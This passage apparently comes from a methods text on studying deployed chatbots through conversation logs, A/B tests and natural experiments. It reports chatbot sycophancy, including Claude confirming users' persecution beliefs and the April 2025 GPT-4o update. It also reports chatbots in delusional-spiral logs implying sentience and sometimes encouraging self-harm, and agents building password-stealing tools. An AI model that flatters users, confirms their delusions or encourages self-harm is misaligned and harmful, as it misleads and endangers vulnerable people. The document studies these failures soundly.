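A language model then answers a few questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, which language they wrote in and how worrying the exchange was on a scale from 1 to 5. If the researchers are studying only one subject, a cheap model can first discard unrelated conversations. Before the 2024 US elections, for example, Anthropic had a model check whether each conversation related to US politics.

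The same stage removes personal data. Tamkin and colleagues prompt the model to describe the user's request in at most two sentences, without names, places or other proper nouns, and the later steps use these summaries instead of the transcripts. They count a detail as private if it could identify one person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people.

To group the summaries, software converts each one into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means places k centres among them, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats until little changes. In symbols, it tries to make

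Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖²

small, where xᵢ is the embedding of summary i and μ(i) is the centre of its group. The groups are somewhat arbitrary, because conversations shade into one another and the researchers choose k. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret, since a spammer could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

Another model names each group after reading 50 summaries from inside it and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, to help it choose a name that distinguishes the group from its neighbours. The system then sorts the groups into broader categories. It drops any group with too few conversations, or with too few separate accounts, because one heavy user could otherwise fill a group alone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from the output of such systems, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. Finally, a model reads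 the descriptions and removes any that still contain private details.

Tamkin and colleagues tested these barriers on 5,000 conversations. They found private information in about 10 percent of the raw conversations, about 1.5 percent of the summaries, and none of the final group descriptions. A model did this scoring too, and had earlier classified 98 percent of 1,237 test examples correctly.

Human reviewers also read 200 conversations and judged 96 percent of the model's summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the model left out some of the requests. In a review of 5,904 group assignments, about 3 percent of the conversations in an average group didn't clearly belong there. The system also put 94 percent of 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics into the correct one of 20 categories. On a second synthetic set, about harmful subjects,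 its accuracy was 84 percent. Claude wrote each synthetic chat from a single assigned topic, so these tests probably lacked the long, multi-topic conversations where most of the summary errors occurred.

None of this amounts to a mathematical guarantee of privacy. The best known guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the output. If D and D′ are two logs that differ by one person's data, a procedure M has to satisfy

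P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for every set S of possible outputs, with ε and δ small. Tamkin and colleagues considered this hard to achieve with free-text descriptions. *Urania* (2025) achieves it by publishing only keywords that many conversations share, so the reader gets less detail. Taking out names may not hide a person anyway, because the rest of the text can suggest their age or gender. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) describes tests in which a model tries to predict such traits from ChatGPT conversations.

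Researchers still used Clio in 2026, with newer models doing the labelling. The 2024 version cost an estimated $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. Labelling by models has some of the same problems as human questionnaires. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which covers 249,834 Claude conversations, changed three rating scales from five points to six to discourage the labelling model from defaulting to the middle value.

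Anthropic's safety staff run Clio with fewer privacy barriers and can trace a group of conversations back to the accounts behind it. In one case, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a spam operation, and Anthropic banned the accounts. The staff also found that Anthropic's automatic safety filters were flagging Dungeons & Dragons players who pasted in their characters' combat statistics.

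### Public, donated and private logs

Outside researchers mostly rely on public collections such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat gathered its conversations by offering people free access to chatbots. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on it, they found that in a large share of conversations people asked for prompts to paste into Midjourney, an image generator. LMSYS-Chat-1M contained more attempts to test what a model could do or would refuse, including a large group of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive text. Programming made up 15 to 25 percent of each collection. On Claude's own website, the largest category was web and mobile app development, with over 10 percent of conversations.

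A behaviour can be more or less common in a public collection than in a product that uses the same model, because the users differ. If a tenth of a collection's users are trying to provoke the model, the collection will probably have a higher rate of refusals and offensive replies than the logs of a homework app. The main advantage of public collections is that anyone can read the transcripts and check the labels.

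Donated logs come from people who download their own chat history and give it to researchers. These logs can cover one person's conversations over months, and the researchers can ask that person what happened offline. But donors volunteer, often because something unusual happened to them, so their logs may not be typical.

| Kind of log | How conversations get in | Main strength | Main weakness |
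| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public collection | People use a chatbot that researchers or others offer for the purpose | Anyone can read and relabel it | Unusual users, and it ages |
| Donated log | Users or their families hand over chat histories | Long histories, plus the person's own account | Few people, who select themselves |
| Developer's private log | People use the ordinary product | Very large and recent | Outsiders generally cannot check it |

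Private logs have gaps too. Companies delete old conversations, and some leave business customers out of their research. A user may also talk to two chatbots about the same problem, so each company has only part of the record.

### Studies of users and studies of models

Many log studies are mainly about people. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* covers topics such as how users break up their tasks and how specific and polite they are. Anthropic used about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people to examine whether someone without coding experience can direct Claude Code, its coding agent. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, has studied who uses the agent in its web browser, how heavily and for what. These studies show who uses the models and what they ask for, which a field researcher would want to know before describing how the models behave.

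To learn about the model, researchers have to label its replies. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) did this for the values that Claude 3 and 3.5 models expressed in real conversations. They worked from the bottom up, arranging the values they found into a hierarchy. Using real conversations avoids one of Feuillade-Montixi and Kees's objections to giving models questionnaires, because the users were asking for help, not asking the model about its values.

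How often a chatbot expresses a value in the logs depends on what users ask as well as on the model. A chatbot that mostly answers programming questions will favour clear code more often than it shows compassion. If compassion became more common in the logs from one year to the next, the model might have changed, or more users might have started asking about personal problems.

### Conversations that could mislead people

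Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could leave people worse at running their own lives. By their definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so the team mostly measured the "potential" for disempowerment. For example, a conversation has reality distortion potential if it could lead the user to false beliefs, whether or not it did.

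The team sampled 1,499,397 conversations on Claude's consumer website from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, discarded those with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical work, and kept 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of distortion. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild, and confirming a delusion counts as severe. Opus also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely, including the user's vulnerability and emotional attachment to the chatbot.

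Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1,140. Severe cases of delegated moral judgments and delegated personal decisions were rarer. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. The team also searched for signs that harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. It found such signs for beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and for actions in 0.018 percent. The team regards these figures as probable minimums because many people who regret a message will never go back to the chatbot to say so.

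According to the group descriptions, users often brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, Claude emphatically endorsed it, and they built on the endorsement. Claude rarely invented a falsehood on its own. In one group, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those on software development.

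To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare. Opus matched 74 percent of them exactly and came within one level of 96 percent. Coming within one level is an easy standard to meet, because a program that answered "mild" every time would do so for everything except the severe cases. Moderate and severe are also just one level apart, and the headline number depends on the difference between them. Sharma and colleagues say that the method gives a broad picture and not a precise measurement.

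To cover a longer period, the researchers rated over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. They used conversations in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps those longer than others. Moderate and severe potential became more common over the year. Users also gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with this potential than to others. User ratings were above average even when a user had apparently come to believe something false, but below average when a user had acted and showed signs of regret.

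Developers have long used people's preferences to train chatbots, so the researchers ran a controlled test of whether this training would encourage disempowering behaviour. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited it, generated 32 replies to each, and had a preference model, which scores replies during training, choose among them. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as the full set, so on these prompts the preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour in Claude.

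### Coding agents at work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) combines two private logs. In Claude Code, the researchers can follow a session from the first request to the last. On the API, where other companies build their own agents, the researchers see thousands of different uses, but only as separate tool calls that they can't reliably join into sessions.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks better models can't be the whole explanation. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given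 it bigger jobs, and the product itself kept changing.

These durations are much shorter than an often-quoted laboratory figure from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, with nobody stepping in, could complete half of the time tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. That figure measures the difficulty of a task in human working time, while Anthropic's measures how long the agent itself runs with a user who may interrupt. Anthropic may be right that people let agents do less than they could, but the gap between the two figures is poor evidence for this, because an agent can finish a job that would take a person five hours in much less time.

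Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Claude most often stopped itself to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), while users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). Claude classified these reasons, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

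The API sample contained 998,481 tool calls, nearly half of them for software engineering. By Claude's estimate, 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 0.8 percent looked irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The researchers sampled individual calls, so an agent that edits files 200 times counts fifty times as much as one that books a restaurant table in four calls. Human reviewers may also check the work at a later stage that Anthropic can't see.

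One of the riskiest groups was agents building hidden ways to steal passwords for other software. Anthropic believes many of these cases were evaluations. If so, its field data includes other people's laboratory experiments, and the researchers, like a model, have trouble telling these from real use because they have only the text to go on.

### Logs from people who had delusional episodes

Random samples of ordinary use contain few of the worst cases, and the privacy rules stop researchers from following those cases closely. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) instead recruited people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They found participants through a survey and the Human Line Project, a support organisation for such people. Nineteen participants provided usable logs, which contained 391,562 messages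 in 4,761 conversations. Most of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o. Journalists had investigated some of the cases, and their reporting matched the logs.

The team, which included a psychiatrist, read through the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did. A Gemini model then scored how well each code fitted every message, from 0 to 10, using the three messages before it as context. The team counted most codes as present at a score of 7 or higher, but required at least 9 for codes about harm.

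People checked 560 of the model's decisions, and it agreed with their majority 77.9 percent of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so researchers commonly report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.566, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The people agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.613 on a related measure, so part of the difficulty lies in the codes themselves.

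The chatbot implied that it was sentient in 21.2 percent of its messages and told users that they or their ideas had great significance in 37.5 percent. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, it discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56.4 percent of cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9 percent. For violent thoughts, the paper gives two rates of encouragement, 33.3 and 17 percent. The lower one is probably an error, because it matches the rate at which the chatbot discouraged violence.

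These logs show that such exchanges happened, in more detail than any anonymous summary could give, but they can't show how common the exchanges are. The team chose the participants because they had been harmed, and left out logs without signs of delusion. The study also has no comparison group of people who used chatbots as heavily and came to no harm. For instance, over a third of the chatbot's messages restated what the user had said, which the team counts as a form of sycophancy. Chatbots also do that in ordinary conversations, and without a comparison nobody can tell whether it was more frequent here.

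### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

Suppose a chatbot encourages a delusion in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. A test with 2,000 prompts drawn from ordinary use would catch at least one case with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18.

If the testers see nothing, what can they conclude? The highest rate p still reasonably compatible with no cases in n trials is the one that would produce a clean result 5 percent of the time:

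(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

With 2,000 trials, the limit is 15 in 10,000, fifteen times the true rate. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean trials.

A log of a million conversations would contain about 100 such cases, which researchers could look for with a classifier, meaning any program that sorts conversations into those with the behaviour and those without. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other conversations that it does not flag. With a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent, it would flag 90 of the 100 real cases, but also 0.1 percent of the other 999,900 conversations, or about 1,000. Only about 8 percent of the flagged conversations would be real cases, and reporting the flagged share of the log as the behaviour's rate would overstate it elevenfold.

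If the researchers know how often the classifier errs, they can correct for it. Writing q for the flagged share and p for the true rate,

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity),

which rearranges to

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, q is 0.00109, and the formula gives back 1 in 10,000. But they have to know the specificity extremely well. Here is what they would calculate from the same log if they had it slightly wrong:

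| Specificity they assume | Rate they calculate, per 10,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 99.95% | 6.6 |
| 99.91% | 2.1 |
| 99.90% (correct) | 1.0 |
| 99.89% | −0.1 |

An error of a hundredth of a percentage point in specificity either doubles the estimated rate or makes it negative. An error in sensitivity matters much less. If researchers assumed a sensitivity of 80 percent when it was really 90, they would estimate a rate of 1.1 per 10,000. To measure specificity to within a hundredth of a percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, people would have to label about 380,000 harmless conversations.

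Reading only the conversations that the classifier flagged takes much less work. A random 200 of the 1,090 flagged conversations would typically show that between 4 and 12 percent were real, or somewhere between 50 and 130 true cases in total. Moore and colleagues read every message their model flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent ones. With only 12 false alarms among hundreds of thousands of messages, the specificity for suicidal thoughts was clearly above 99.9 percent. A strict cutoff helps keep false alarms this low, but it probably misses more real cases, and researchers can't count those by reading only the flagged messages.

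Sharma and colleagues processed their main sample without anyone reading the conversations. Their 1,140 severe cases are about 1 percent of the conversations that passed the first filter. If Opus wrongly rated 1 percent of those conversations as severe, false alarms could account for nearly all the cases. The 50 hand-labelled conversations can't exclude this, since even 50 harmless conversations with no false alarms would only put the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 3/50, or 6 percent. The group descriptions are specific enough that many of the cases must be real, but the 0.076 percent figure is better evidence that severe cases are rare than that they occur at that rate.

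The claim that such cases are rare depends on how many the classifiers miss. To check the first filter, the team ran the full ratings on 5,000 conversations from the thumbs data, including those the filter would have discarded. The filter would have removed about 12 percent of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale. But this check compares one model with another, so it can't detect cases that both missed.

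Grouping can also miss rare patterns. If the minimum group size is 50, a pattern with 30 examples is either left out or merged into a broader group. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't suited to finding a single instance of extreme misuse. It is better at finding common patterns that nobody expected. Researchers can use a classifier to count a rare behaviour that somebody has already described.

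### Association and cause

Even perfect labels wouldn't show what caused what, because users decide which model to talk to, what to talk about and when to stop.

Two models that behave identically can have different overall rates of worrying replies if people use them for different things. For example, both might produce a worrying reply in 8 percent of conversations about relationships and 0.5 percent of those about programming. If 80 percent of the first model's conversations are about programming and 20 percent are about relationships, its overall rate is 2 percent. If the second model's conversations are 40 percent programming and 60 percent relationships, its overall rate is 5 percent, which makes it look two and a half times as bad.

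Different products attract different people. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, the oldest third of the Character.AI users were over 33, while the oldest third of the Replika users were over 41. Those samples contained only 43 and 28 people, but a company comparing its own logs with a rival's would also have to account for differences between the two groups of users.

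Researchers can compare similar conversations by splitting the log into groups. *When Chatbots Accommodate* groups conversations by the users' messages alone, which reduces the chatbot's influence on the grouping but doesn't remove it. A user's second message already responds to the chatbot's first reply, so a flattering chatbot can change the messages that researchers use to sort its conversations. Grouping by the opening message alone would avoid this, but it would ignore everything the user reveals later.

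Because users choose when to stop, the length of a conversation is also hard to interpret. Moore and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts how many messages remain in a conversation, on a logarithmic scale, from whether the current message contains a given behaviour and how far along the conversation is. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, conversations went on for more than twice as long. The romance may have kept people talking, or lonely people may be more likely both to start a romance and to stay for hours, with the chatbot's words making little difference. The researchers say that such messages could either promote heavy use or result from it.

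Anthropic's findings about experienced users of Claude Code may partly reflect who kept using it. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns against 5 percent for newcomers. Anthropic's interpretation is that people learn to supervise the agent by watching and stepping in, instead of approving every action. That is plausible, but anyone who had a bad experience and gave up after 30 sessions isn't in the experienced group. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would remove that difference, though the product would have changed in the meantime.

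The rise that Sharma and colleagues found during 2025 began to steepen at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase was gradual, which doesn't fit a sudden change of model very well. People had moved towards riskier subjects, but the rates had also risen within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as Claude made fewer obvious mistakes, people may have given fewer thumbs down to bad code, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of those with a rating. The researchers can't tell which from the log, because it contains nothing from the people who didn't click.

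## Randomised and natural experiments on live products

A chatbot company decides which users get which model, so it can run experiments as well as study its logs. If it assigns models at random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the model. Users still use the product for their own reasons during the experiment. Companies call this kind of field experiment an A/B test.

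### How a live randomised test works

For each user i, let Yᵢ(1) be some outcome with the new model, such as the number of messages they send in a week, and let Yᵢ(0) be the same outcome with the old model. The effect on that user is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Nobody can observe it, because each user gets only one of the two models. But random assignment makes each group a fair sample of all the users, so the difference between the group averages,

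Ȳ(new) − Ȳ(old),

estimates the average effect. Its standard error is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀), where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations in the two groups and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of users.

With random assignment, researchers don't need to know how users differ from one another. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers, cites a field experiment at two companies in which developers using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, completed about 26 percent more tasks. A comparison of logs from developers with and without Copilot could show a similar gap even if the tool had no effect, because keen developers adopt new tools first.

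Random assignment makes the groups comparable only at the start. If the new model annoys some people so much that they leave, and the company surveys only those who remain, the new model will look better than it is. Analysts therefore try to count everyone they assigned, whatever those people did later. They also have to assume that one user's version doesn't affect another user's outcome. That assumption fails if people post screenshots of the new model's replies and users of the old model change how they talk to it. A test that lasts a week measures only the effect during that week, some of which may be due to novelty.

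Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes seven-day tests of this kind on social chatbots in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. From July 2024 to April 2025, seven of eight newly deployed models increased engagement over the baseline. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in "engagement breadth" and 19.4 percent in "engagement depth". This is good evidence that the new models caused people to chat more during those weeks, but because Meta chose engagement as the outcome, it isn't evidence that people were better off.

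Rare harms are hard to detect even with the right outcome. Suppose the old model encourages a delusion in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and the new one does so in 2. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 percent significance level, a company needs about

n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₀) / (p₁ − p₀)² ≈ 235,000

conversations in each group, where p₁ and p₀ are the two rates. It needs more if a few heavy users supply many of the conversations, and more again if the classifier makes mistakes.

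### Bans, outages and updates as experiments

Outside researchers can't randomly assign ChatGPT's users to experimental conditions. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in research on social media. The platforms routinely run large experiments but seldom disclose them, and they have let only a few selected academics run experiments of their own. The paper proposes using open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build and alter parts of the service. The big commercial chatbots don't allow this, so independent researchers often have to wait for a natural experiment, an event that changes the product for reasons unrelated to its users.

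*Beyond Code* argues that a sudden loss of access is more informative than gradual adoption, because a ban arrives for everyone at once. The study uses Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 and compares Italian developers with developers in France and Portugal. The method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (Italy during − Italy before) − (comparison during − comparison before).

In an invented example, Italian developers go from 10 contributions a week to 8 while French developers go from 12 to 11, so the estimated effect of the ban is −2 − (−1) = −1 contribution a week. This calculation uses the change in France as an estimate of what would have happened in Italy without the ban. Researchers therefore have to assume that the two countries would otherwise have moved in parallel, and that nothing else, such as a public holiday, affected only one of them. They can check whether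 the countries moved in parallel before the ban, but not whether they would have continued to. Some Italians also got round the ban with software that disguised their location, which would make the effect look smaller.

An outage is sudden too, but it often takes down more than one service. In November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world. If office workers got less done that day, ChatGPT's absence was only one possible reason. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), which mentions this outage, researchers instead had knowledge workers go without language models for four days, keep a diary and then give interviews. This removed only the models, and the diaries could reveal gaps in working routines that would not appear in a usage log. But people who have agreed to give something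 up and write about it are likely to notice its absence more than they otherwise would.

A model update affects the product more directly than an outage, and researchers can compare conversations before and after it. They have to know the date of the update and assume that the users, their requests and the rest of the product stayed the same. An update can also disrupt a study of a commercial chatbot by changing what participants see partway through, as Zhu, Weatherwax and colleagues (2026) point out in *HARP*. Their solution is a research platform on which people talk to a live model in a mock scenario while the researcher controls its prompt, tone and length of reply. The researcher regains control of the model but loses the natural setting.

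### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the rollout the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. By Sunday it had decided the new version's behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it started restoring the old one.

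OpenAI has published two accounts of what happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company gave too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and the tests.

In the last stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the training process makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also found that memory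 made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour. The offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those in the launch process tracked sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies, and patterns of use. Experienced staff also talk to each new model at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them said this one felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style.

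OpenAI then had to choose between its quantitative results and the impressions of a few testers, and it launched the model because users had responded well. It has since called this the wrong decision. The programmer Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the testers. In hindsight that's right, but a company that held back every update that felt slightly off to someone would probably release very few. The testers' remarks would have been more useful if they had led to a specific test before the launch.

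*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article, reports that users complained after the release that ChatGPT had become obsequious. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the model also endorsed harmful statements. OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company spent two days watching early use and feedback. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

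The A/B test may well have measured its outcomes correctly, but users can prefer a model in a short trial and still be worse off with it. The test was also partly circular, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn a thumbs up and then used thumbs up to help judge whether it was an improvement. A live test estimates effects only on the outcomes it records. With the same random assignment, OpenAI could have run a sycophancy classifier on both groups' replies, or asked both groups a month later whether they regretted any decision they had discussed with ChatGPT.

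Users' approval is a poor guide to sycophancy, as the thumbs data from Claude's logs also suggested. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a majority of participants who had a choice picked a sycophantic chatbot over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because the advice was better. The study also followed people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with such a chatbot, and found that interacting with other people then felt more effortful and less satisfying to them.

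Not all users object to flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy, though not of this update specifically. About 9.5 percent of the discussions expressed serious concern, for example that the chatbot validated harmful thoughts, and about 1.3 percent reported a loss of trust. Other users welcomed the behaviour, and some compared it to established techniques in psychotherapy. So complaints after a release can alert a company to a fault, but the company can't tell from their number how many people the fault affected.

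The episode is hard to use as a natural experiment, even though the new model arrived and disappeared within days. The full update ran without the corrective system prompt only from Friday until late Sunday. Comparing those days with the preceding weekdays would be misleading, because people probably have more personal conversations at weekends. The preceding weekend is not a good baseline either, because it was Easter. Even a good comparison would measure the effect of the whole update, not of the thumbs signal alone.

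OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems of personality, reliability, hallucination or deception block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also planned, in some cases, an "alpha" phase for users who volunteer to try a model early, and said it would announce even subtle updates. The promised changes address the failure that OpenAI describes. But the company published no figures for the A/B test, such as its size, its length or how strongly users favoured the new model, so outsiders can't judge how misleading the result was or whether a longer test would have corrected it.

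### Emotional use of ChatGPT in logs and in a trial

A month before that update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The study used both logs and a randomised trial to examine how often people use ChatGPT emotionally, especially by voice, and how this affects them.

For the logs, they wrote prompts that turned a language model into 25 classifiers. Five broad ones looked for loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, dependence and problematic use anywhere in a conversation. If one of these gave a positive answer, narrower classifiers looked for particular signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. The team made about 36 million such classifications on over 3 million conversations, without anyone reading them. (On its website, OpenAI gives the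 scale as nearly 40 million interactions, which makes the sample sound larger than the paper does.)

The researchers compared a random sample of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for live spoken conversation, with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Power users' conversations triggered every classifier more often, in some cases more than twice as often. But among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most people almost never triggered most of the classifiers, while some in the top tenth triggered them in over half their conversations. Over time, most users' rates stayed level or fell, but a small group's rose. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in those people's lives had caused the rise.

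In the trial, participants used ChatGPT accounts created for the study for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly gave each person a text-only version of ChatGPT, one with a neutral voice, or one with a more engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each person personal topics, practical topics, or no set topic. Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. The researchers had registered their research questions in advance, and paid 100 dollars to each person who finished.

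Of the 2,539 people recruited, only 981 completed the study, or about 109 for each of the nine combinations. If people dropped out for different reasons in different groups, those who remained would no longer be comparable. After four weeks, participants were on average less lonely and socialised less, but because every group used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.

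The results on voice and text depend on the analysis. Phang and colleagues report that people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text, after controlling for how long they had used the chatbot. But the version someone gets can change how long they use it, so comparing people with equal usage means comparing groups that random assignment didn't create. Fang, Liu and colleagues published a fuller report of the trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, in March 2025 and revised it in October. The revised version reports no significant effect of any assigned condition on the four outcomes, and should replace the earlier claim that voice helps.

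The same version reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. This is the trial's best known finding, but it is only an association because the researchers did not randomise how much people used the chatbot. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.217 between total use and the change in socialising, so use accounts for about 5 percent of the variation (0.217² ≈ 0.047). People who socialised less to begin with also tended to use the chatbot slightly more. Heavy use may isolate people, or people may turn to a chatbot when their social lives are getting worse.

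In both the logs and the trial, a small group of people accounts for much of the emotional use, and heavy use is associated with signs of dependence. Finding both patterns in two studies makes it less likely that either results from how one study found its subjects. It doesn't establish that heavy use causes dependence, because people in both studies chose how much to use ChatGPT.

The conversation logs and the trial gave different results for voice. In an initial set of 398,707 ordinary conversations, most of the classifiers for emotional signs fired 3 to 10 times as often for voice as for text. In the trial, where the researchers assigned each participant to text or one of two voices, they found no clear increase with voice, and the chatbot's messages showed more emotional signs in text than in either voice. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation choose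 voice. That is probably much of the explanation, and without the trial a reader of the logs could easily have assumed that voice caused the difference. But nearly 70 percent of the participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and many had to discuss topics they hadn't picked. The researchers expect that such unnatural use reduced emotional behaviour, so the trial may have missed an effect that voice has on people who like it.

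*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) included the comparison group that the MIT trial lacked. For two weeks, first-year university students texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote a short daily journal entry. Texting Sam did not provide the same psychological benefits as texting a fellow student. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, told UBC News (*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026) that students have many chances to meet people and that chatbots might be more valuable to isolated groups, such as the elderly. Sam was a research chatbot, and the trial was not paired with an analysis of a commercial product's logs. The study by OpenAI and MIT remains unusual in combining a trial with such an analysis.

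### Studying people who did not sign up

The participants in the MIT trial gave informed consent, and an ethics board had approved the study. Phang and colleagues write that users should know about and opt in to any experiment relating to emotional well-being. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update don't mention asking users in the A/B test for consent. The company presumably regarded the test as ordinary product development, although the test changed how a chatbot responded to people who were angry or in distress.

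In *LLMs beyond the lab*, the philosopher Mollen (2025) defends research in real settings before he criticises it. Benchmarks cover only the abilities their designers thought of, and may not measure what they claim to. Forecasts of a technology's social effects are often wrong. Some things can therefore be learned only from use, and a small, closely watched test should do less damage than a release to everyone. The April update supports this argument. OpenAI moved from a small test to all of ChatGPT within two days, and a longer test with better measures would have exposed far fewer people to the fault.

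Mollen's objections follow four principles common in research ethics. Researchers should avoid harm, but in an open setting they may not know whom they have affected and so can't compensate them. Research should also do some good, yet companies increasingly decide what to study and may keep the results. Respect for autonomy requires that people know about a study and can refuse, which is difficult if their employer or a government office is testing the system. Finally, risks should be distributed fairly, which is unlikely if companies test wherever the rules are weakest.

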